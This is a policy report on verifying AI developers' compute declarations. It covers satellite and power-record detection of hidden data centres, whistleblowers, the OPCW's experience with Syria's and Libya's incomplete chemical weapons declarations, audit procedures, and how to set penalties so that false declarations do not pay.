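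The bill might not lead to remote checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed by a House committee would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" on-site audits instead, and would give it up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, argues that the audits should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise prepare for them. The requirement Rehman quotes also covers only chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not help find an undeclared data centre in the United States.

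### What satellites and power records can reveal

Satellite operators sell images of almost any place on Earth, so searching for undeclared data centres does not require the suspected country's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes looking for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI's researchers also use news reports and building permits. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

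Epoch AI can also estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units and the fans on them. It uses the cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computing equipment draws, and uses that to estimate the number of chips. For example, if the equipment draws 100 megawatts and each chip accounts for 1.74 kilowatts, including its share of other equipment, there are about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

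On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily secret, since the group concentrates on large, recent sites and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States. The method can also miss large sites, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

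Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of cooling and power with training times for chips as fast as the H100 at 40 percent utilisation.

| Chips at the site | Power | Visible from outside | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Just under 3 days | 29 days |
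| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of detection at about 10,000 chips. They base this on a single image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Still, a site with 10,000 chips could finish a training run at the EU threshold in a month.

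Electricity companies' records can also help investigators find data centres, which use a lot of power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories. The U.S. government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts, so investigators would have many other sites to rule out. A developer could also stay off utility records by generating its own power, although it would then need fuel and, in many places, an air-quality permit.

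These limits assume that the developer isn't trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer could build underground, release heat into a large body of water or put the data centre inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, though one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Hiding a data centre also creates more people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build one underwater, and someone at one of those companies might disclose the project.

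A developer could avoid building a large site by spreading a run over many small ones. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work of the 10,000-chip site, minus what they lost communicating over long distances. Scher and Thiergart expect covert runs to take this form if a treaty bans large ones, which is one reason they would track chips rather than search for buildings. For small sites that inspectors know about, they suggest limiting how much data can enter and leave each group of chips. Answers to users' questions would fit within the limit, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not.

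### Cloud customers and insiders

A developer that rents chips may have no site of its own for inspectors to find. A regulator could require cloud companies to verify who their large customers are, as banks do, and to report any that rent enough chips for a large training run. Their records could then lead the regulator to a developer that had never filed a declaration. The developer might evade these checks by using a shell company or renting from a provider in a country without the rule. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a provider should have noticed a violation but did not report it, inspectors could treat its silence as a sign of complicity.

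Insiders can reveal hidden sites and hidden uses, and a large training run usually has many insiders. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people knew about a violation and had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be only 18 percent.

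Real employees don't decide independently whether to report a secret project. If they all fear prison or believe the project protects their country, adding more employees does little to make a report more likely. A government can also choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular in-person interviews, so that employees have a chance to speak even if their employer monitors their messages. They also suggest rewards like those from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million.

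Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people who know about a run. They mention that developers could be required to train AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but at least some people would then know it had done so.

### How soon a search could work

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the quickest methods to set up, because they need little new technology. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a careful state could evade them. Chip tracking would be more robust but would require access to the supply chain and a way to trace chips already in use. Baker and colleagues give no date for a complete system, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that countries could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within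 a few years" if they made a serious effort.

The search gets harder over time because better chips and training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could forever prevent violations at a fixed level of compute or capability. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while others prepare defences against what those models can do.

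### Inferring compute from a model's performance

If a developer releases a model, regulators can test it without finding the data centre and use scaling laws to estimate its training compute. The estimate is rough, because small differences in performance correspond to large differences in compute. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction errors, followed roughly this rule when neither model size nor data held it back:

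**loss ∝ 1 ÷ compute^0.05**

Using ten times as much compute reduces the loss by only about 11 percent, so a better training method that reduces the loss by 5 percent makes a model look as if its developer had used 2.8 times as much compute.

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better training methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a model that another developer trained two years earlier with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by using about an eighth of the compute, or roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

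| Time for the required compute to halve | Estimated compute of the new model |
|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 14 months | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the developer declared 6 × 10²⁴, the figure would match the middle estimate, but the true total could still be above the EU threshold. These are also averages for the whole field, so one company may be well ahead of the trend because it has a secret method or used distillation.

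A regulator could ask the developer to demonstrate its method by training two small models, one with the method and one without. If the method saved only a third of the compute, it could not explain a tenfold gap. A larger saving would be harder to interpret because some improvements work better at one scale than another.

Baker and colleagues also note that tests of public products miss models that a company or government uses only internally. Regulators cannot test a model that its developer trains in secret and never releases.

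## When a declaration proves incomplete: the chemical weapons record

Once inspectors find signs of undeclared work, they have to establish what the declarant left out and whether it did so on purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has been trying to do this in Syria since 2014 and has not finished.

### Two declarations

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must make two declarations within 30 days. One covers its chemical weapons and every plant that has produced them since 1946. The state must destroy all of these, and OPCW inspectors check the inventory and witness the destruction. By July 2023, member states had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

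The other declaration covers civilian industry, and the state updates it every year. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or *schedules*, according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. The declaration also covers large plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

| Category | Example | Declare above, per year | Inspection possible above, per year |
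|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams at a research laboratory | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most chemicals | 10 tonnes for most chemicals |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a weapon | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, a solvent | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

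### Routine inspections and trade secrets

In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, roughly 5,000 industrial sites were open to inspection, and the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It inspects Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites more often than the others, according to the risk they pose. It chooses sites in the other two categories by a weighted random draw, which spreads the inspections among countries.

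The Convention also limits how many of these randomly chosen sites inspectors may visit in one country:

**yearly limit = 3 + 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower**

A country with 100 such sites can receive inspections at up to eight of them a year, or 8 percent, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or 2 percent. If each year's draw is independent, a site in the first country has a 57 percent chance of being inspected at least once in ten years, compared with 18 percent in the second. A similar limit on AI inspections would favour the largest developers.

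The host government gets 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for the two lower categories. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and output with the declaration, and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A chemical plant is hard to rebuild in five days, but an AI developer could delete a training run's logs in minutes, so inspectors of AI compute would need to secure the records before announcing a visit.

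Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their formulas and processes. The Convention addresses this through *managed access*, rules that limit what inspectors see while still letting them answer the question they came to settle. The inspected side may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

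OPCW teams can also protect secrets by running their chemical analyser in a "blinded" mode, which reports only matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention. A compute auditor could similarly use software that examines a job on the developer's premises and reports only whether the job changed a model's weights and, if so, which model's. Both sides would first have to inspect the software.

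### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cover only declared plants, but the Convention also provides for *challenge inspections*. Any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

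The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of the landing and let it inside within 108 hours. Inspectors watch the exits in the meantime, so trucks cannot easily leave unnoticed, but the state has several days to clean up indoors.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser has to name the place and explain its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, and the Council may make it pay some of the costs if it judges the request abusive. The accused state could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. After almost 30 years, a first request would be an extraordinary accusation, which makes governments even less willing to make one.

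An AI treaty could reduce this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of visits that require no accusation. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year, and both did so routinely until the pandemic.

### Syria's first declaration

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, an area outside Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States and Russia then negotiated a plan under which Syria joined the Convention that September. Bashar al-Assad's government disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Arab world. *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) reports that an international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared chemicals removed from Syria and, over the following years, of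 all 27 declared production facilities.

The OPCW certified only that Syria had destroyed the chemical weapons it declared. Al-Bab notes that some people on social media took the certification to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

In 2014, an OPCW team began to test whether Syria's declaration was complete. Syria amended it about 20 times over the next decade. By May 2026, the OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved seven, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria had not declared or inspectors had not verified.

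Some of the earliest evidence came from laboratory samples, in which inspectors found traces of warfare agents that Syria had not declared. In 2016 the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, judged many of the government's explanations scientifically or technically implausible. As with North Korea's plutonium, the samples showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not how much had been left out or where it had gone.

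The other evidence came from attacks. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin at Ltamenah in March 2017, three years after the declared stock had left the country. Al-Bab (2021) points out that the government must have either held back some sarin in 2013 or made more since.

In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in those attacks, declare everything it still had, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 member states suspended its rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. The Assad government still had not made a full declaration when it fell in December 2024.

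A 2013 Council decision allowed inspectors to visit other sites in Syria that a member identified as part of the weapons programme, so members didn't need to request a challenge inspection. But the OPCW still depended on the government for safe passage, documents and witnesses.

### After the government fell

The new government let inspectors in, and they began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20. At that pace, visiting the rest would take nearly five years.

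In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders and several large containers for chemical ingredients at a site near Aleppo. Inspectors could not visit until it was safe enough. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, over a dozen of the containers were empty and the cylinders were gone, according to the OPCW's February report. Syrian officials said that the cylinders had left the site on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard, where inspectors found pieces that might have come from them.

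The OPCW sent Syria a formal note about the cylinders on 28 January and shared it with all member states a week later. Syria opened an investigation and reported preliminary findings, but had not finished by late May. The loss may have been an accident, but either way, inspectors lost evidence in the five months between the tip and the visit, even though the government was cooperating.

Samples from barrels buried elsewhere in Syria contained one warfare agent, and a second round of samples revealed another. The government also handed over 34 boxes of documents in January and three more in March, which held over 7,500 pages. By October, it had submitted around 100,000 documents, Syria's state news agency reported in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

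War in the region forced the inspectors to leave on 17 March. They returned that spring and in May visited several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. They found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records. According to Hit 96.7, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said the inspectors found more than 70 munitions in total, as well as ingredients for sarin. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

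In June, Syria added to its declaration another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In July, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, which Newsday describes as a reward for its cooperation. In August, inspectors found that the stored items matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. In November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

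Russia, an ally of the Assad government, told the UN Security Council in June that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that the finds needed careful verification. Finds of this size at several locations would have been hard to stage, and they are consistent with the samples and attacks that had raised suspicion years earlier, although Syria's new government benefits from exposing its predecessor.

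The declaration may still never be complete. Katoub told Arms Control Today that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration" and that Israeli airstrikes had complicated the search (Flatoff 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Lennie Phillips, who led an OPCW investigation team in Syria from 2015 to 2017, told the Security Council that the new government had no institutional knowledge of the programme and that former officials were unlikely to provide accurate information (summarised in United Nations, *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme*).

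### Libya's second disclosure

Libya's declaration also proved incomplete, though on a smaller scale. Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up its chemical weapons in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, which inspectors verified. Libya had destroyed about half of it when civil war broke out in 2011. Gaddafi fell that year, and the new authorities reported another stock that included several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent. Inspectors visited in January 2012 to verify it, and Libya finished destroying its mustard agent two years later.

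The OPCW had not published a list of unresolved issues with Libya's declaration like the one it kept for Syria. For seven years, Libya seemed to be a model of voluntary disarmament while still holding part of its arsenal.

In both countries, inspectors learned where hidden weapons were only after the government that had hidden them was gone. These cases cannot show how common such concealment is, because similar stocks might remain hidden wherever the government has survived. Companies change leadership more often than dictatorships do, so an AI regulator could require a new owner or chief executive to review past compute declarations within, say, six months and correct any errors. Like Syria's new government, the new leaders might need help finding out what their predecessors had done.

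### A procedure for gaps in a compute account

Suppose that in the 90-day example, the developer lists 320 records as serving customers, but an auditor can't find matching bills. The hours in those records would be enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The explanation could be a free service, a labelling error or a hidden run. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Step | Time limit | What happens |
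|---|---|---|
| Written question | Day 0 | The inspectorate lists the 320 records and asks which service each one supported |
| Answer and supporting records | Day 10 | The developer identifies the services and supplies the job logs, code and usage data |
| Interviews | Day 20 | Inspectors speak separately to the engineers who ran the jobs |
| Site visit | Day 30 | Inspectors examine the original logs and the chips |
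| Published status | Day 30, then monthly | The inspectorate reports whether the issue is open, corrected or resolved |

The ten-day deadline comes from the Convention, which gives a state ten days to answer another member's formal request for clarification. That should be enough for a developer that already has the records. If the developer misses the deadline, the inspectorate should go straight to the interviews and the visit instead of sending another letter.

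The duty to preserve evidence has to start before inspectors raise a question. The OPCW repeatedly asked Syria to protect suspected sites and hand over documents, but the Aleppo cylinders still disappeared. A developer should therefore have to keep its model files and the logs behind its daily hashes until the inspectorate closes the quarter's account, even after the sample has been drawn.

Interviews can reveal things inspectors didn't know to ask about, as they did near Aleppo. Those experts spoke after the government they had worked for was gone, whereas an AI company's engineers would still depend on the company for their jobs. Inspectors should therefore interview the engineers without managers present, and the engineers should have the same legal protection as whistleblowers.

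For the site visit, the developer could use managed access. It might refuse to hand over the source code but offer to let inspectors read it on an isolated computer or to rerun some of the jobs while they watch. If it refused every alternative, the issue would remain open.

Publishing the status of open issues lets outsiders see whether the developer is making progress. The OPCW's report of May 2026 was its 152nd monthly report on Syria, and the count of open issues made it hard to claim that the OPCW had accepted the declaration. A compute inspectorate could publish the number of open issues, their age and the accelerator-hours involved without revealing trade secrets.

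But Syria's issues stayed open for years, and a developer could also try to outlast the inspectorate. To give the developer a reason to answer, the auditor should add the disputed hours to the unexplained part of the account after perhaps 60 days. If 10.8 million hours were already unexplained, as in the earlier audit example, adding the 6.9 million in these records would raise the largest run that the auditor can't rule out from about 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

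### Honest errors and changing answers

The number of times a government corrects its declaration is a poor guide to its honesty. Assad's government amended its declaration about 20 times without making it complete, but Syria's new government has also amended it and will probably have to do so again. What each correction explains and when it comes are better guides.

An honest error usually has a cause that inspectors can test. For example, the developer might reply that its scheduling software labels every job as inference unless an engineer enters something else. If so, the same mistake should appear in other clusters and in small experiments that nobody would bother to hide. Inspectors could pick 50 jobs at random from those that engineers left unlabelled and check whether the software labelled them all as inference.

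A dishonest developer is more likely to change its answer each time inspectors produce new evidence. It might first say that the chips were serving customers. If the bills don't match, it might say that the chips were running internal tests. If the code turns out to have updated a model's weights, it might call the job a failed experiment. Each answer accounts only for the evidence the developer has seen so far. Inspectors should keep every version, with its date and the name of the person who signed it.

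The direction of the errors also matters, because careless mistakes should sometimes overstate training and sometimes understate it. If the two were equally likely, the chance that at least 11 out of 12 errors would understate it is 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3 percent. A pattern that lopsided would be strong evidence of a common cause, but not necessarily of deceit. The faulty label in the scheduling software would also push every error in the same direction, though inspectors would still have to test that explanation.

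Inspectors can learn more from a developer's first answer if they don't reveal all their evidence at once. If the developer knows the power meter raised the suspicion, it can invent a story that fits the readings. Inspectors could instead ask what the chips were doing that week and compare the answer with the readings. But before they accuse the developer of lying, they should disclose the evidence and give the developer a chance to respond, as U.S. customs does with importers.

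## Setting penalties so that a false declaration does not pay

If inspectors conclude that a developer lied, the penalty has to be larger than what the developer stood to gain from lying. How much larger depends on how likely inspectors were to catch the lie.

### When lying stops paying

Suppose a developer that lies successfully gains *g*. If inspectors catch it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty *b*. With a detection probability *p*, its average result is (1 − p) × g − p × b. An honest developer gains and pays nothing, so lying stops paying when:

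**p > g ÷ (g + b)**

Avenhaus (2004) derived this condition in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector and an inspected party each choose the best response to the other.

Sometimes the developer keeps its gain even after inspectors catch it. It may have used a hidden run to get a product out first, and no regulator can take back what its engineers learned. Lying then stops paying only when:

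**p × b > g**

Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) used this version, in which offenders keep the proceeds whether or not they are convicted, and conviction adds a penalty. Avenhaus applied it to fare dodgers on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, inspectors need to check 5 percent of passengers so that dodging saves no money on average.

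The table shows the detection probability needed to deter a lie worth $100 million. The largest penalty is 3 percent of an annual turnover of $30 billion.

| Penalty | If the developer loses the gain | If it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99% | Cannot deter |
| $90 million | 53% | Cannot deter |
| $900 million | 10% | 11% |

If a developer can keep what it gains from a false declaration, a penalty smaller than that gain cannot deter it, even if inspectors catch every lie. If the penalty is large, it matters much less whether the regulator can take the gain away.

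A gain of $100 million is not much for such a developer, which takes in about $82 million a day. If a false declaration were worth $1 billion, the $900 million penalty would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were above about 53 percent and it also lost the gain when caught. If the developer kept the gain, the penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain.

*p* must be the chance that the developer actually pays the penalty. If inspectors find 60 percent of false declarations but can prove only half of those cases, *p* is 30 percent. The penalty must also be the one the developer expects, which may be far below the legal maximum. The middle row shows the result if the regulator usually imposes a tenth of the maximum.

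False accusations weaken deterrence too, because honest developers can then also lose money. Avenhaus's model adds the expected cost of a false alarm to the gain from lying. If an honest developer had a 20 percent chance of facing a $50 million investigation, the probability of detection needed to deter lying would rise from 10 to 11 percent with a $900 million penalty, and from 50 to 55 percent with a $100 million penalty.

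In theory, a government can save money by checking less and punishing more. A 10 percent chance of paying $900 million costs a company the same on average as a 20 percent chance of paying $450 million. Becker found this reasoning incomplete, partly because judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems too harsh. He also cited evidence from U.S. crime statistics that offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Companies may respond differently, but an executive who expects to leave before the company is fined also has reason to give the size of the fine less weight.

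### What the AI laws allow

The EU has by far the largest fines. *Article 101* of the AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A negligent violation is enough for a fine. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation when it sets the amount. It must first give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

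The clause expressly covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it mentions this alongside the Commission's formal requests, so it is less clear whether the clause covers a false compute figure in a developer's notification. The Commission could probably treat a false figure as a breach of the duty to notify, which carries the same maximum fine.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had reduced the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York and Illinois also set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety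 Law* (2026).

| Law | Maximum fine | Conduct covered | Detection needed to deter a $100 million lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models, giving false information, refusing a request or denying access to a model | 10% |
| California | $1 million per violation | Missing documents, certain false statements, unreported incidents, breaking the developer's own safety framework | 99% |
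| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | Broadly similar duties | 99%, then 97% |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | The same as California, plus skipping the annual audit | 99%, then 97% |

The last column assumes that the developer has a turnover of $30 billion and loses the gain if inspectors catch the lie. If the developer kept the gain, none of the state fines could deter a single lie of this size. A developer could be fined more than once if it made many false statements, but it would take 100 violations at California's maximum fine to reach $100 million.

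The state laws also don't punish a false compute figure, because they don't require developers to report compute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The engrossed text, an earlier version of the law, also requires a developer to file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts. It sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day the developer leaves false information uncorrected, which would take 274 years to add up to $100 million.

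A new company with large investors and few customers faces even smaller penalties. The EU's 3 percent exceeds €15 million only once turnover passes €500 million, so a smaller developer risks a fine of at most €15 million. To deter a lie worth €100 million, a fine of that size would need an 87 percent chance of detection. The state penalties in California and Illinois apply only to "large" developers, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that all three states set the limit at $500 million in annual revenue. A company could raise billions from investors and train a model above the compute threshold while its revenue stayed below that limit.

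Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties in California and Illinois. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

As of early December 2026, no fine under any of these laws appears to be public. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the Commission has had its powers for four months. Even later, a lack of fines would not show that developers were honest. Buechel and Muehlheusser point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that the same number of detected violations can result from little misconduct and close monitoring, or from widespread misconduct and hardly any monitoring.

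### How U.S. customs scales its penalties

U.S. customs law bases penalties on how much duty the government lost and how much the importer was at fault. Suppose an importer brings in goods worth $1 million on the domestic market and avoids $100,000 in duty with a false declaration. It must always pay the missing duty, and the maximum penalty is added to that amount.

| Fault | Maximum penalty | In this example | If the importer discloses first |
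|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Twice the lost duty | $200,000 | Interest on the duty |
| Gross negligence | Four times the lost duty | $400,000 | Interest on the duty |
| Fraud | The domestic value of the goods | $1 million | $100,000, equal to the lost duty |

The penalties for negligence and gross negligence also can't exceed the domestic value of the goods. If the false statement did not affect the duty, the maximum penalty is 20 percent of the value on which customs calculates duty for negligence, and 40 percent for gross negligence.

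To get the lower penalty, the importer must disclose the violation before learning of a formal investigation. It must also pay the duty it owes, either when it discloses or within 30 days after customs tells it the amount.

If the penalty is a multiple of the gain, the detection rate needed to deter lying doesn't depend on the size of the shipment. When an importer that is caught loses the gain and pays *k* times as much again, lying stops paying once the probability of detection, *p*, exceeds 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). A penalty of twice the duty requires 33 percent detection, and four times the duty requires 20 percent. In the example, the fraud penalty is ten times the duty and requires only 9 percent. But the government has to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence. An importer that expects customs to prove only negligence will weigh the gain against the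 $200,000 penalty instead.

A compute regulator could quite easily adopt the three levels of fault, treating a wrong utilisation figure as negligence, repeated errors after a warning as gross negligence, and forged logs as fraud. Finding an equivalent of the lost duty would be harder. The cost of the hidden computation is easy to estimate but may be far below the gain from hiding it. Erben and colleagues estimate that a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs $7 million. A penalty of four times that amount would deter a lie worth $100 million only if the chance of detection were at least 78 percent. Turnover is a better basis for penalties on large developers, although it measures what a company can afford rather than what it gained.

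### Making a confession cheaper than silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can reward self-correction without making violations more attractive by setting the penalty for those who report themselves equal to, or slightly below, the expected penalty for keeping quiet.

Suppose a developer has hidden a run worth $100 million and inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding it. If they find it, the developer loses the $100 million gain and pays a $900 million penalty, so staying silent costs $200 million on average. If the developer can confess by giving up the gain and paying $95 million, confessing costs $195 million, and it should confess. This option hardly weakens deterrence, because a developer still deciding whether to lie would expect to lose almost as much as it would without the option.

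When developers report their own violations, the regulator saves the cost of searching for them. Developers that report also face a certain but smaller fine instead of a small chance of a ruinous one, which helps those that dislike risk. Kaplow and Shavell found that the savings are larger when inspections are unreliable, because without self-reporting inspectors would need to carry out more of them to achieve the same deterrence.

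The reward for self-correction has to depend on the probability of detection. At 10 percent, silence in the example costs $100 million on average, the same as giving up the gain, so any added fine would make silence less expensive than self-correction. At 5 percent, silence costs only $50 million, and the developer would keep quiet even if the regulator asked only for the gain. Self-correction therefore works best for false records at known sites and does little about secret data centres, which inspectors are least likely to find.

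Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large penalty reduction for confessing while the authorities have little evidence and a small one once they have a lot. Otherwise a developer could lie and confess only if inspectors came close to finding out. For random checks of compute records, the deadline for the full reduction could be just before the inspectorate draws its sample, because a developer that learns its false record is in the sample already faces near-certain detection.

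Even a well-designed reward will not get every company to report its violations. A company may not know that it broke a rule, or may underestimate its chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell also thought that many real schemes reduced penalties too little.

Processing confessions costs money too. If a check costs *c* and it costs *d* to process a report and collect the payment, the regulator saves this much for each violation that a developer reports:

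**saving = p × c − (1 − p) × d**

If a check costs $50,000 and a report costs $10,000, requiring a formal report saves $2,000 when the detection probability is 20 percent and loses $4,000 when it is 10 percent. These sums hardly matter for a violation worth $100 million, but they are a reason not to demand a formal report of every mislabelled job.

A confession may also save no inspection effort when inspectors monitor everyone anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of roadside police, who have to stay in place for other drivers even if one driver admits to speeding. Power meters in a data centre would likewise have to stay on after a developer confessed to one hidden run.

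Competition authorities have had more success with confessions. *Triggering Inspections*, a paper on EU cartel policy, reports that roughly two-thirds of the European Commission's formal charges in cartel cases over the period it examined relied on applications for leniency. But each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first, while a developer that hides a run in its own data centre has no partner to worry about. A regulator could create some of the same pressure by offering leniency to the cloud companies and employees who helped.

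### Sanctions other than fines

Some sanctions take away the gain directly. Customs can seize smuggled goods, and an AI regulator could order a developer to stop selling a model it had declared falsely. The Commission could do this through its power to restrict access to the EU market. If the developer in the example earned a quarter of its $30 billion turnover in the EU, a complete ban on its sales there would cost about $20 million a day in revenue. After 44 days, the loss would match the maximum fine of $900 million.

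A ban also hurts customers, who may have built the model into their own products, so officials may be reluctant to impose one. A developer that expects them to hesitate will discount the threat. The regulator could reduce the harm by restricting only new sales, though existing customers would then keep paying the developer.

A halt to training affects outsiders less, and it fits the offence, since a developer usually hides a run to gain time on competitors. At about a dollar per accelerator-hour, roughly the price implied by Erben and colleagues' estimate, idling 100,000 accelerators for 30 days would waste $72 million of capacity. The delay to the next model would probably cost the developer more. But inspectors would have to verify the halt, and a developer that had hidden one run could try to hide another.

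Loss of trusted status is a milder sanction. A regulator can divide companies into one group that it inspects rarely and another that it inspects often and fines more heavily, and move violators into the second. A company in the first group has a reason to comply even if the immediate fine is small, because it wants to stay there. The economist Winston Harrington proposed this in 1988 to explain why many companies obey rules despite infrequent inspections.

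Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model with volunteers in a laboratory. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, which they attributed to limits on how well people calculate their best choice. For the same reason, a regulator that achieves 11 percent detection when the deterrence condition requires 10 percent should not expect everyone to become honest, so it needs a generous margin.

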